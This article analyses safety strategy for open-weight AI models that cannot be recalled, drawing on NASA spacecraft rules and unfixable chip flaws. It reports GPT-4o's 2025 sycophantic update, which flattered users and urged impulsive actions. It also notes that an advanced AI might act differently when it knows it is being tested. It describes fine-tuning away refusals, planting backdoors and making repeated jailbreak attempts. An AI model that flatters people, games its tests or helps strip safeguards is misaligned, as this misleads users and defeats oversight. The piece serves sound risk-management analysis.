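# Safety strategy for AI models that cannot be recalled or updated after release

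## What does it mean that a released model cannot be recalled or updated?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. In practice this is permanent, because anyone with a copy can keep it, change it and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back, repair it or see how it is used. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the AI industry's safety procedures rely on the developer being able to restrict access to a model, monitor its use and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Developers of open-weight models lose those powers at release, so most of their safety work has to happen beforehand.

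### Weights, hosted models and safeguards

A language model takes in text and produces text in reply. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training. During training, computers run the model on trillions of fragments of text and gradually adjust the weights to improve its output. The finished weights are a set of files, and anyone who has those files and large enough computers can run the model.

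Many developers run their models on their own servers and let people use them through a website or an API (application programming interface, a connection through which one program sends requests to another). ChatGPT works this way. A model offered like this is called a hosted model. Its customers send questions and receive answers, but they never receive the model's weights.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", though people often use the two interchangeably. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The distinction hardly matters for recall, because the weights alone are enough to run and change a model.

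The usual way to change a finished model is fine-tuning, further training on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than building a model from scratch. The US telecommunications agency NTIA, which studied open-weight models under a presidential order, gives the example of users adapting a model to a language or culture that its original training left out. People have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

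Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, and they can be inside or outside the model's weights. The main safeguard inside the weights is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Safeguards outside the weights include filters on inputs and outputs, checks on who holds an account, and staff who look for patterns of abuse. Users of a hosted model face both kinds. The only safeguard sure to come with downloaded weights is refusal training, which users can remove by fine-tuning. They can also leave any accompanying filter switched off. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary data can even weaken refusals by accident.

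A determined misuser can run an openly released model without its filters, but the filters still have some use. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by technical staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes them as useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as a component that other companies can build into their own products.

### Recall, updates and sight of use

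Releasing a model is "irreversible" in the sense that the developer gives up three separate powers: taking distributed copies out of use (recall), changing copies that people already have (an update channel), and knowing what people do with them (sight of use). A company can have one of these powers without another. A toy maker can recall a toy that it has no way of updating, and a software company may be able to patch a program without knowing what anyone uses it for. A company that hosts its own model normally has all three, and in April 2025 OpenAI needed all three within five days.

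OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished by Friday. The update made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The tests before launch had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to release the update.

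OpenAI staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see the problem. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the company places before every conversation, and this quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version for all users. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

Casper and colleagues compare this episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025 and that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, since one organisation may download the files many times and a single copy may serve thousands of people. If gpt-oss-120b had had the same flaw, OpenAI would have had no usage records from other people's machines and would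 have depended on outsiders to report the problem. A new system prompt would not have affected anyone already running a copy with their own instructions. OpenAI could have posted corrected weights, but the faulty ones would have kept working wherever someone had saved them. With this permanence in mind, OpenAI put gpt-oss through unusual tests before release.

The GPT-4o flaw was mild compared with what worries people about AI, but a well-funded company tested the update in several ways and still found the flaw only once people were using it. Because the model was hosted, the company could fix it within days. If the weights had been published, the company would have discovered the flaw just as late, and correcting it would have been up to each user.

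A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of the copies other people run, but keeps full control of the version on its own servers. Moonshot, a Chinese company, offered its model Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own API on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For those twelve days, Moonshot could have done everything OpenAI did in April 2025. Since then, it can do so only for customers who use its servers. A developer can publish the weights of a hosted model later, but it cannot undo the release.

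### What the developer keeps

After release, a developer can still publish a better version, warn users, enforce its licence and ask hosting sites to take the files down. AISI's staff see real value in some of these measures. Stopping downloads slows the spread of a dangerous model, and a safer replacement can make that model obsolete sooner, since most people want the newer one.

None of these steps reaches a copy that someone has already downloaded. Model weights are data and can be run without contacting the developer, so every remedy depends on someone else's cooperation. A better version helps only those who install it, and Tse and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees that companies building on a model will do so. The developer has no full list of who holds copies, so a warning has to be public, and misusers may learn from it which version is worth keeping.

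Licences have a similar weakness. Many forbid harmful uses, but NTIA calls such terms hard to enforce, and a developer cannot act on a breach it does not know about. Removing a model from a hosting site closes one source, but people who have the files can still share them in other ways. The French company Mistral AI showed how easy this is in December 2023, when it published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, which lets users pass pieces of a file directly to one another with no central server to shut down.

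Developers and authorities have slightly more control over very large models after release. NTIA observes that people usually run very large or heavily used models in commercial data centres, whose operators can be served with legal demands. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. This protection weakens as smaller models, which are easier to run, gain the same abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of research from a group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the leading models from a year earlier or less.

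### Why developers publish weights anyway

For many users, the permanence that prevents a safety recall is part of the appeal of open weights. A business that builds on a hosted model has to accept whatever changes its provider makes, including updates like the April 2025 one, and the provider may retire the model altogether. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that open weights give people a dependable base that no provider can alter or withdraw.

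Research is another reason to release a model's weights. Some studies of how models work internally require access to the weights, and AISI's own Model Transparency team depends on that access for part of its work. It also lets outside researchers check a developer's claims about a model.

Local control matters to hospitals and banks, which can run a model on their own machines without sending records to anyone. It also matters in places with no internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone. Open weights can also be much cheaper. AISI compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, the cost per task was $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

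Releasing weights also spreads power over the technology. It lets smaller companies compete, and it lets countries and communities, not just a few rich firms, study and adapt advanced AI for themselves. Tse and colleagues particularly emphasize this benefit, and they have a stake in it, since Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, co-wrote their framework. But AISI, whose job is security, also describes the benefits of openness as real.

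### How far open-weight models trail

The permanence of a release matters more because open-weight models in late 2026 are capable. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on its general index, two points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three below Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison.

Researchers usually express the remaining gap between open-weight and hosted models as a length of time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available hosted model reached it. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests into one scale for its general comparison. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) identifies the hosted model that an open one most resembles and calculates the lag from their release dates.

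| Source | Open-weight model | Ability compared | Lag behind hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General; cyber | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
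| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the leading US model | General | 177 days |

AISI bases its estimate on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short cybersecurity tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need a specialist with ten years' experience. Given five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The second is a set of simulated computer networks that the model has to break into without human help. In AISI's main example, the attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and the networks lack the active defenders a real company might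 have.

Estimates differ on whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests open-weight models have gained ground on cyber. Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Raschka finds that several flagship open-weight models since 2024 arrived two to six months behind. Overall, the gap seems to be a few months, narrowing with each open release and widening again with each new hosted model, rather than following a steady trend. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind a month later.

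The true lag could be shorter or longer than these figures. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so a skilled attacker might get more from them than AISI did. But companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the lag longer. Test scores may also overstate what open-weight models can do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI gave leading models eleven tasks from its own daily work, the open-weight ones struggled even when the task was well defined.

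The lag gives defenders time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. By September Z.ai had published GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that it too could build complete attacks without help. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI's independent cyber scores also put the two models fairly close, at 160 for GLM-5.3 and 165 for Mythos Preview. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet on users' machines into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

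## How do engineers design machines they will not be able to repair?

Spacecraft engineers, like developers of open-weight models, have to do most of their safety work before release. Nobody can visit a probe on its way to Mars to replace a cracked bracket or a dead chip. Two rulebooks from NASA centres, based on decades of such missions, cover most of the methods. One is NASA Goddard's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025), from the Maryland centre that builds many of the agency's science satellites. The other is a similar list from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California (JPL, 2025) for its own missions, many of them to other planets. A project can depart from these rules if it explains the risk it is taking, though at JPL a waiver can need the approval of as many as nine people.

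### Margins that shrink as a design matures

A resource margin is capacity that a design deliberately leaves unused, such as weight, electrical power or computer memory. Spacecraft nearly always get heavier and need more power as engineers fill in the details, so an early design that only just fits its rocket will probably not fit once it is built.

Goddard sets a minimum margin for each stage of a project. The mass margin is 15% at the requirements review, 10% at the preliminary design review, 5% at the critical design review and 2% when the parts are ready for assembly. After that it can fall to zero, because engineers can weigh the finished craft. The power margin starts at 25% in the earliest studies and ends at 5%.

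These margins come on top of the growth that engineers already expect. Suppose a rocket can carry a spacecraft of 1,000 kg (without fuel), the current design weighs 800 kg, and the engineers predict that it will grow by 100 kg. That leaves 100 kg, which Goddard divides by the current 800 kg to get a margin of 12.5%. The design would pass the preliminary design review but would have failed the earlier requirements review, which demands a larger margin because engineers know less at that stage. Goddard keeps this reserve for the whole mission, to cover what it calls "unknown unknowns", instead of dividing it among the teams.

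Organisations calculate margins differently, so their percentages are hard to compare. NASA Ames' *Space Flight System Design and Environmental Test* (2018), a standard for lower-cost missions, sets mass margins of 30%, 20%, 15% and 5% at the same four reviews. Ames counts expected growth as part of the margin and divides by the rocket's mass limit, so the same spacecraft would have a margin of 20% under its method. Ames also uses large margins to save money, because a team with plenty of margin can skip much of the fine optimisation that a tight design needs.

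Engineers leave some computing capacity spare at launch. Goddard recommends keeping half of the processor's time and half of the working memory free at the start of a project, and 30% at launch. The 30% is for maintenance in flight, since most missions outlast their planned lifetime and will need new software. For memory that nobody can rewrite after launch, the final margin can be zero. According to NASA's comparison of its centres, JPL has asked for a margin of 75% when engineers choose the processor, falling to 20% at launch. JPL often builds things that nobody has built before, and has found that software for such missions tends to grow substantially.

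### Factors of safety

Engineers use a factor of safety to make a structure stronger than it should need to be. They estimate the limit load, which NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) defines as the greatest load a structure may meet in service under all expected conditions. They then multiply this load by the factor of safety and design for the result. For metal structures, the minimum factor against breaking is 1.4. If engineers plan to test the same hardware that will fly, they also apply a factor of 1.25 against yielding, or harmful permanent bending.

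For example, a metal bracket with a limit load of 10,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a small car, must not yield below 12,500 newtons or break below 14,000. Before launch, engineers load it to 12,000 newtons, or 1.2 times the limit, which is more than it should ever meet in flight but not enough to damage it.

NASA expresses the result as a margin of safety:

margin of safety = strength ÷ (limit load × factor of safety) − 1

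If the bracket breaks at 15,400 newtons, its margin against breaking is 15,400 ÷ 14,000 − 1, or 0.10. A bracket passes if its margin is zero or more. One that breaks at 13,300 newtons has a margin of −0.05 and fails, even though it could carry a third more than the greatest expected load.

Engineers use a larger safety factor when they know less about a material or when a failure would be worse. Glass in a robotic spacecraft needs a factor of 3 if engineers test it and 5 if they rely on calculation alone. NASA allows calculation alone only for glass that does not hold pressure. Load-bearing straps and fabrics need a factor of 2, or 4 if their failure could cause a death or the loss of the vehicle. For metal structures, projects that want to skip strength tests generally have to use larger factors, but NASA does not accept a larger factor alone as a reason to skip them.

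All of this depends on knowing the limit load. NASA requires engineers to first define the loads and service environment well, and it assumes materials whose properties are already well understood. The factor of 1.4 is a fixed rule, not a probability of success. NASA keeps it because experience with similar structures has shown it to be adequate, and projects need individual approval to use statistical methods instead.

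### Redundancy

A strong part can still fail, so engineers look for single points of failure, which are parts whose loss would end the mission. JPL generally requires that no single failure prevent a mission from meeting its minimum goals. It allows exceptions if a project has taken steps to prevent the failure and can show that it is unlikely. Functions that protect human health, property or the environment may have to survive two or more failures.

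Engineers usually include a spare, but a spare helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the original. Suppose a radio has a 1% chance of failing during a mission. If two such radios fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If one failure in ten comes from a cause that disables both, such as a fault in a shared cable, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 900.

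NASA Goddard therefore tells engineers to look for anything that ties a spare to the part it backs up, such as wires that can short against each other or faults that prevent the switch to the backup. Software needs the same care because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. When engineers change the main and backup copies of flight software, Goddard requires them to update one and check that it works before updating the other.

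### Testing in flight-like conditions

"Test as you fly" means testing the complete system in conditions as close as possible to the real mission. A spacecraft that works well on a laboratory bench may fail in a vacuum or when it runs on its own battery. JPL asks engineers to test in conditions at least as harsh as flight, and operators to then keep the craft within the limits that the tests covered.

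Goddard asks for 1,000 hours of running time on all flight electronics before launch, including the spares. The last 350 hours should be free of failures, and at least 200 of those should be in a vacuum. The testing is meant to expose parts that fail early in life and to reach rare combinations of events, since modern chips can produce trillions of combinations, too many to simulate.

Goddard recommends that software for the most important missions run continuously for at least 72 hours without an error, in a test that uses realistic daily routines. Some faults build up slowly, as when a program gradually fills the memory, and engineers may never see them if they keep restarting the computer during tests.

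Goddard wants engineers to requalify even a part that has already flown if a new mission will use it in a different environment or in a different way. It also prefers software testers who did not write the software, because programmers tend to test the uses they had in mind.

Goddard accepts that nobody can fully reproduce space on Earth, so it asks each project to list how its tests differ from flight and to assess the risk of each difference. Even if the tests matched flight perfectly, a limited number of successes could not rule out a rare failure.

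### Watchdog timers and safe mode

Some faults will appear only after launch, often when nobody on Earth is in contact with the craft. If the computer freezes, a watchdog timer can restart it. The timer is a counter, usually in separate hardware, that the main software has to reset at regular intervals. When the software freezes, the counter runs out and the hardware restarts the computer. The timer does not need to diagnose the fault, but it does not catch software that is doing the wrong thing while still resetting the counter on schedule.

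A restart may also not help if the computer reloads the same corrupted data. JPL therefore designs its software so that if one restart does not restore stable operation, the next uses less of the saved information, until the computer is back in a configuration that engineers have fully tested. Some missions have carried a separate, minimal version of the software that can run without the file system.

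Safe mode covers a wider range of faults. When onboard checks detect a threat, the spacecraft shuts down nonessential systems, keeps itself powered and at a safe temperature, and waits for instructions. JPL requires that it still be able to receive commands and send at least a simple radio signal to Earth. It should typically be able to survive in this state for 14 days, so that one missed contact does not become an emergency.

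Goddard adds that a fault that triggers safe mode must not also be able to disable it, and that safe mode should use as little equipment as possible. A complicated emergency mode has more ways to fail and may depend on the part that has just broken.

Engineers also have to decide what should trigger a craft's fault response. If the threshold is too low, harmless oddities keep interrupting the mission, and if it is too high, the response comes too late. JPL tells designers to make the craft respond to behaviour that is dangerous, not merely unexpected. Sometimes stopping is the most dangerous choice. A probe that shut down its engine halfway through entering orbit could fly past its planet, so engineers design the craft to finish such manoeuvres despite a fault.

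Safe mode buys time. It is useful because there are people on Earth who can work out what went wrong and send a correction.

### Most spacecraft can be updated

Nobody can change a spacecraft's hardware after launch, but engineers can usually replace its software by radio, and NASA's rules protect their ability to do so. JPL requires that any part engineers could reprogram on the workbench remain reprogrammable once installed in the spacecraft. Goddard wants teams to rehearse before launch by sending a real software change from the mission's control centre to the finished craft. It also warns against any design that lets operators switch off the receiver for their commands.

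Voyager 1 shows the value of a working update channel. NASA launched the probe in 1977, and by 2023 it was more than 15 billion miles away. On 14 November 2023 it stopped sending readable data, but controllers could tell it was still receiving their commands.

In early March 2024, according to NASA, engineers commanded Voyager 1 to send back a copy of the memory in one of its three computers, the one that packages data for transmission to Earth. About 3% of that memory was corrupted. The engineers traced the problem to a single chip, which may have worn out or been hit by a particle from space.

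The Voyager 1 team could not repair the chip, so they decided to move its code to other parts of the memory. No single free space was large enough, so they divided the code into sections, stored these in different places, adjusted them to work together and corrected every reference to the old locations. They first sent the code that handles engineering data, on 18 April. A radio signal takes about 22.5 hours each way, and on 20 April the team received readable data about the state of the spacecraft for the first time in five months.

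The repair needed a working receiver, a way to inspect the memory, spare room in that memory, and people who could understand 1970s software.

### How an update ended the Viking 1 mission

Viking Lander 1 touched down on Mars in July 1976 for a 90-day mission and was still sending pictures and weather reports six years later. By January 1982, three of its four batteries were losing capacity. Battery experts reviewed the problem that August, and engineers prepared a new charging routine to make the batteries last longer.

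Engineers sent the Viking lander new instructions for charging its batteries in November 1982. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) gives the date as 19 November, while a NASA mission history gives 11 November. The lander did not send its next expected signal. Engineers first suspected that a battery switch had tripped. Within about a week they realised that they had written the new instructions over the settings for pointing the main antenna, so it was no longer following the Earth.

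The lander had started with two command receivers, but one had failed years earlier. That left the mission with a single point of failure, because the other receiver was permanently connected to the main antenna, and every command and reply depended on where that antenna pointed.

In January 1982, engineers had also given the lander a timer, similar to a watchdog, in case its remaining receiver failed. If the lander missed eight contacts in a row, a period of 56 to 64 days, it would start transmitting without a command. But it would still transmit through the main antenna, so the timer depended on the same settings that the update had destroyed. Goddard's rule that a fault must not disable the protection against it covers this problem.

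Engineers spent four months trying to recover the lander. They calculated where the antenna might be pointing and timed commands for when it might sweep past the Earth. Working under pressure, they left a required sequence out of three early transmissions, which made them useless. In February 1983 they sent 312 commands in a single session. Mudgway describes several other theories about what was wrong on board, but nobody could confirm any of them without a signal. In April, JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced that contact probably could not be restored, with one more attempt to listen planned for 5 May.

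The update that ended the mission was a reasonable attempt to extend it. An update channel must be able to change important parts of a machine in order to repair them, so a mistaken update can also destroy the machine. An attacker who gained control of the channel could do so on purpose. Current rules address both dangers. NASA Goddard tells engineers to protect the integrity of commands as well as the ability to send them, and asks for expert review and up-to-date simulations before they change a command procedure. JPL wants changes to critical settings to receive the same scrutiny as a full software update, the kind of check that might have saved Viking.

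### Start-up code that nobody can change

Some software is permanent. When a phone or games console turns on, its main chip runs a small program called the boot ROM (read-only memory), which the manufacturer builds into the chip. On many devices, this program checks that the next piece of software carries the manufacturer's digital signature before letting it run. That software checks the next piece, and so on until the device is ready to use.

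Manufacturers make this first program unchangeable because if they could rewrite it after sale, an attacker might be able to as well, and then no one could trust any of the later checks. This also means that a mistake in the program lasts as long as the chip.

In September 2019, a security researcher disclosed a flaw of this kind in Apple's A5 to A11 chips, used in every iPhone from the 4S (2011) to the iPhone X (2017). It let someone with physical access to the device bypass the start-up checks, and no software update could remove it. The attack did not work over the internet, and its effects did not survive a restart, so it was a much smaller threat to most owners than a flaw that could be exploited remotely.

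Apple's newer chips, starting with the A12 in 2018, did not have the flaw. For older devices, Apple could only strengthen the defences around it. Many of these devices had a separate security processor that protected the owner's data, and in 2020 Apple changed its software so that some affected models would refuse to unlock that data after a suspicious start-up. Researchers soon found a way around this restriction on some of the chips.

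The affected devices stayed in use for years. Apple had started selling a new iPad with an A10 chip only days before the disclosure, and that iPad could still run the new version of iPadOS in September 2024. Apple kept selling an iPod with the same generation of chip until 2022.

Nvidia's Tegra X1 chip, the processor in the Nintendo Switch, had a similar flaw. Researchers disclosed it in April 2018, after Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million of the consoles. Nvidia confirmed that a person with physical access to a device could run unauthorised software on it, but that nobody could exploit the flaw remotely.

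The chip had a small space for corrections to its start-up code, but manufacturers could write to it only at the factory. Consoles with a correction began to appear in the summer of 2018, and a revised chip followed in 2019, but neither helped people who already owned a Switch. Nintendo could still ban modified consoles from its online services, because it ran those services. It was still issuing software updates for the original Switch in November 2025, more than seven years after the disclosure.

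In both cases, the manufacturer could fix devices it had not yet sold and strengthen whatever it still controlled around the faulty part. The flaw disappeared only as people stopped using the old devices.

### Principles to test against AI models

These practices suggest eight principles for products that their makers cannot repair. Each is a condition that a released AI model either meets or does not.

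| Engineering principle | What would have to be true of a released model |
|---|---|
| Know the greatest load before choosing a factor of safety | The developer can measure the most harm that a capable user could do with the model |
| Keep a larger margin when the design is new or the tests are weak | The developer demands more distance from dangerous abilities when a model is unlike earlier ones |
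| Make backups fail independently | No single change, such as one round of fine-tuning, removes every safeguard |
| Test the product as people will use it | The tests include modified copies and copies running without filters |
| Provide a safe state that the original fault cannot disable | The model can fall back to a harmless state, and the person misusing it cannot prevent this |
| Keep an update channel, protect it and rehearse using it | A correction can reach copies already in use, and attackers cannot take over the route |
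| Put defences around any part that cannot change | The developer or someone else controls a barrier that still works if the safeguards in the weights fail |
| Plan for a longer life than the maker intends | The case for releasing the model still holds years later, while people keep using old copies |

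## Where does the comparison with spacecraft and chips break down?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for about two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, makes the strongest case for treating AI like a space probe. His essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, not open-weight models. Much of the argument still applies to open-weight models because it concerns anything that its makers cannot get back.

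### The argument from space probes

Yudkowsky begins with Viking 1, the Mars lander that NASA lost when a software update stopped its antenna from tracking the Earth. In his view, the ability to send updates never made the lander accessible. It was still on another planet, and the update channel made up for the distance only as long as the channel worked. He compares the channel to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up but do not remove its weight.

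Yudkowsky's next example is Mars Observer, a probe that cost $813 million and went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, built up in the pipes and exploded when the craft brought its engine back into use. NASA understood the physics and chemistry, had flown earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth could reproduce eleven months of weightlessness in the probe's plumbing. Yudkowsky concludes that tests never quite match first use, so statistics drawn from them cannot guarantee that a mission will succeed.

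Yudkowsky also discusses the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building in 1929 to stop a German invasion. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, which the forts did not cover, and France fell before it could correct the mistake. He thinks superintelligence poses the same problem in an extreme form, because people can only experiment safely on AI systems too weak to kill everyone, and those systems always differ from the ones that could.

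The point about access applies fully to released models. Viking at least had a receiver, but a copy of a model on a stranger's computer has no link to its developer. The point about testing also applies, since people will run a model for years with tools and methods that did not exist when the developer tested it.

The comparison with the fall of France fits released models less well. A commenter on the essay calls a try "first" to the extent that it differs from everything before it, and "critical" if failure would be unacceptable. Every release of weights is irreversible, but most have not been critical in this sense, because society could absorb the harm and the developer could do better next time. That becomes less true as models gain more dangerous abilities.

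### Models survive changes that would destroy a rocket

Some machine-learning researchers reject the rocket comparison because trained models tolerate errors far better than rockets do. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often dozens. Swapping two neighbouring layers does little harm to its performance, while swapping a rocket's fuel tank with one of its fins would wreck the rocket. With a little fine-tuning afterwards, researchers could remove up to about half the layers of Meta's Llama 2 70B before its scores on question-answering tests collapsed. Making a model bigger also tends to make it more robust, but a rocket may not fly if its fuel tanks are doubled in size.

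These researchers conclude that a developer does not have to get everything right, because a small mistake in training usually makes the model slightly worse rather than causing a disaster. They also argue that training differs from computer security because nobody is looking for ways to defeat the developer while the model trains.

This is a good answer to the idea that any small error is fatal, and it suggests that accidents are easier to avoid than the rocket comparison implies. But the same toughness makes released weights harder to protect. A model that still works after someone deletes many of its layers will, unsurprisingly, also work after someone trains away its refusals. Attackers can often get what they want from a model with the kind of clumsy change that would usually make a rocket fail. The critics themselves accept that some users will attack a model once it is in use.

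### Users can rebuild the model

Apart from wear and NASA's own updates, the probe that reaches Mars is the one engineers tested. For a released AI model, the developer's tests cover only the original version. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes how users fine-tune a model, merge it with others, compress it to run on cheaper computers, or connect it to tools that let it act on its own. Other people then download the result and change it again.

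Toh and Jain oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models, arguing that developers learn little about the copies by testing the original. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model for less than $200. Their argument is sound for behaviour, since a model that refuses harmful requests on the day of release may comply a week later, but it is too strong for ability. Removing refusals exposes abilities the model already has, which the developer can measure before release. Adding knowledge is generally harder. Casper and colleagues note that models seem to acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

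Developers can therefore still learn a lot from testing, provided they test for the changes others might make after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning. New tools are harder to account for, because a developer cannot test a model with software that does not exist yet.

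Modification also makes it harder to know what is in a model. Casper and colleagues describe open-weight models passing between many people, often in several countries. Any of them could add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, and it may be hard to work out who was responsible. A spacecraft team chooses its suppliers, but someone who downloads a modified model may know only the username of the person who changed it.

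### People look for weak points

An independent spare protects a spacecraft well against chance failures from radiation and wear, but a person who wants to misuse a model will look for a way past all its safeguards at once, and can keep trying.

Suppose a model refuses 99% of the different ways of asking for something harmful. Someone who happens to make one such request has a 1% chance of getting an answer. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and 300 attempts raise the chance to 95%. In practice, attempts are not independent, because a skilled attacker learns from each refusal and a method that works once will probably work again.

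The provider of a hosted model may notice an attacker's failed attempts and close the account, but when the model runs on the attacker's own computer, only the attacker sees them.

An adversary also makes it harder to set a limit load. A rocket puts about the same stress on a bracket whoever launches it. The "load" on a model depends on who tries to misuse it, how skilled they are and how much they can spend, and it can grow after release if someone publishes a better method. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) is about profiling likely misusers before a developer publishes weights. Tse and colleagues include the source of the threat among the factors that should determine a model's safety margin. They say open-weight models need a different margin from hosted ones because a developer can add so little protection after release. But they also say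 nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open weights.

Testing may also be less reliable for AI models. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that a rocket cannot tell whether it is on a test stand and behave differently there, but an advanced AI might. Hosted models have this problem too, though their providers have a better chance of noticing the change in behavior later.

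### One modification can serve everyone

Exploiting the start-up flaws in Apple and Nvidia chips required physical access to each device. With an open-weight model, one person can remove the safeguards and upload the modified copy for everyone else, who can use it without knowing how to fine-tune a model. If the work costs $200 and 10,000 people download the copy, the cost is two cents per person.

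People already share models in this way for serious crimes. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is stronger evidence than a count of modified models, many of which people may never use for harm. Toh and Jain note that public sites host millions of models, many derived from a fairly small number of original releases. They see this as a sign of how much innovation open release allows and how quickly a model can spread beyond its developer's knowledge.

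### The owner may not want the protection

When Viking 1 stopped transmitting, NASA lost its own mission, so it had a strong reason to prevent the failure. Someone with a faulty toaster also has a reason to answer a recall notice. But when a criminal uses a model for fraud or a cyberattack, the victims may never have heard of the model, and the criminal wants their copy to keep working as it is.

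Releasing a corrected version can therefore reduce accidents without preventing misuse. A clinic whose model gives bad medical advice will probably install the corrected version, because the fault hurts its patients and its reputation, but a fraudster has no reason to. The closest equivalent in spaceflight is JPL's stricter rule for functions that protect people and the environment. Released models should likewise meet a higher standard for preventing harm to outsiders than for performing well.

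Safe mode has the same problem, because it depends on an owner who wants it. The closest equivalent in a model's weights is a refusal, which a misuser can train away. A shutdown feature in the accompanying software would not help much, because the user can replace that software. Goddard's rule that a fault must not be able to disable safe mode cannot be met here, because the "fault" is a person with complete control of the machine.

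Responsible users can still build their own safe mode. A hospital can set up its system to stop and call a doctor when the model's answers look unreliable, and the hospital has good reason to leave that feature on.

### More people can inspect, repair and defend

Openly released models have an advantage over spacecraft because anyone with enough computing power can study them, whereas only NASA could repair Voyager 1. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the most advanced of its time.

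Outsiders can fine-tune a model to repair it as well as to strip its safeguards. But a harmful modification only has to work for the people who want it, while a repair has to reach everyone who might cause or suffer harm. A repair that 95% of users install does a lot to prevent accidents, but the other 5% may include everyone who intends to misuse the model.

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, including on private code that they would not send to a provider. They can also often update the things that attackers target, even though nobody can update the model. If a software company uses a model to find a flaw in its product, it can send its customers a fix.

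This helps only if the fix reaches users in time. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox exploited the gap between a fix becoming public and users installing it. The advantage also depends on the kind of harm. Software makers can repair a flaw on millions of computers within days, but nobody can protect people from fraud or a new disease that quickly.

### Old models fade but do not wear out

Newer models gradually replace older ones, much as new phones and consoles replace those with faulty chips. This makes accidental harm easier to control, because if a model gives bad advice and a better one is free, many users will switch without a recall.

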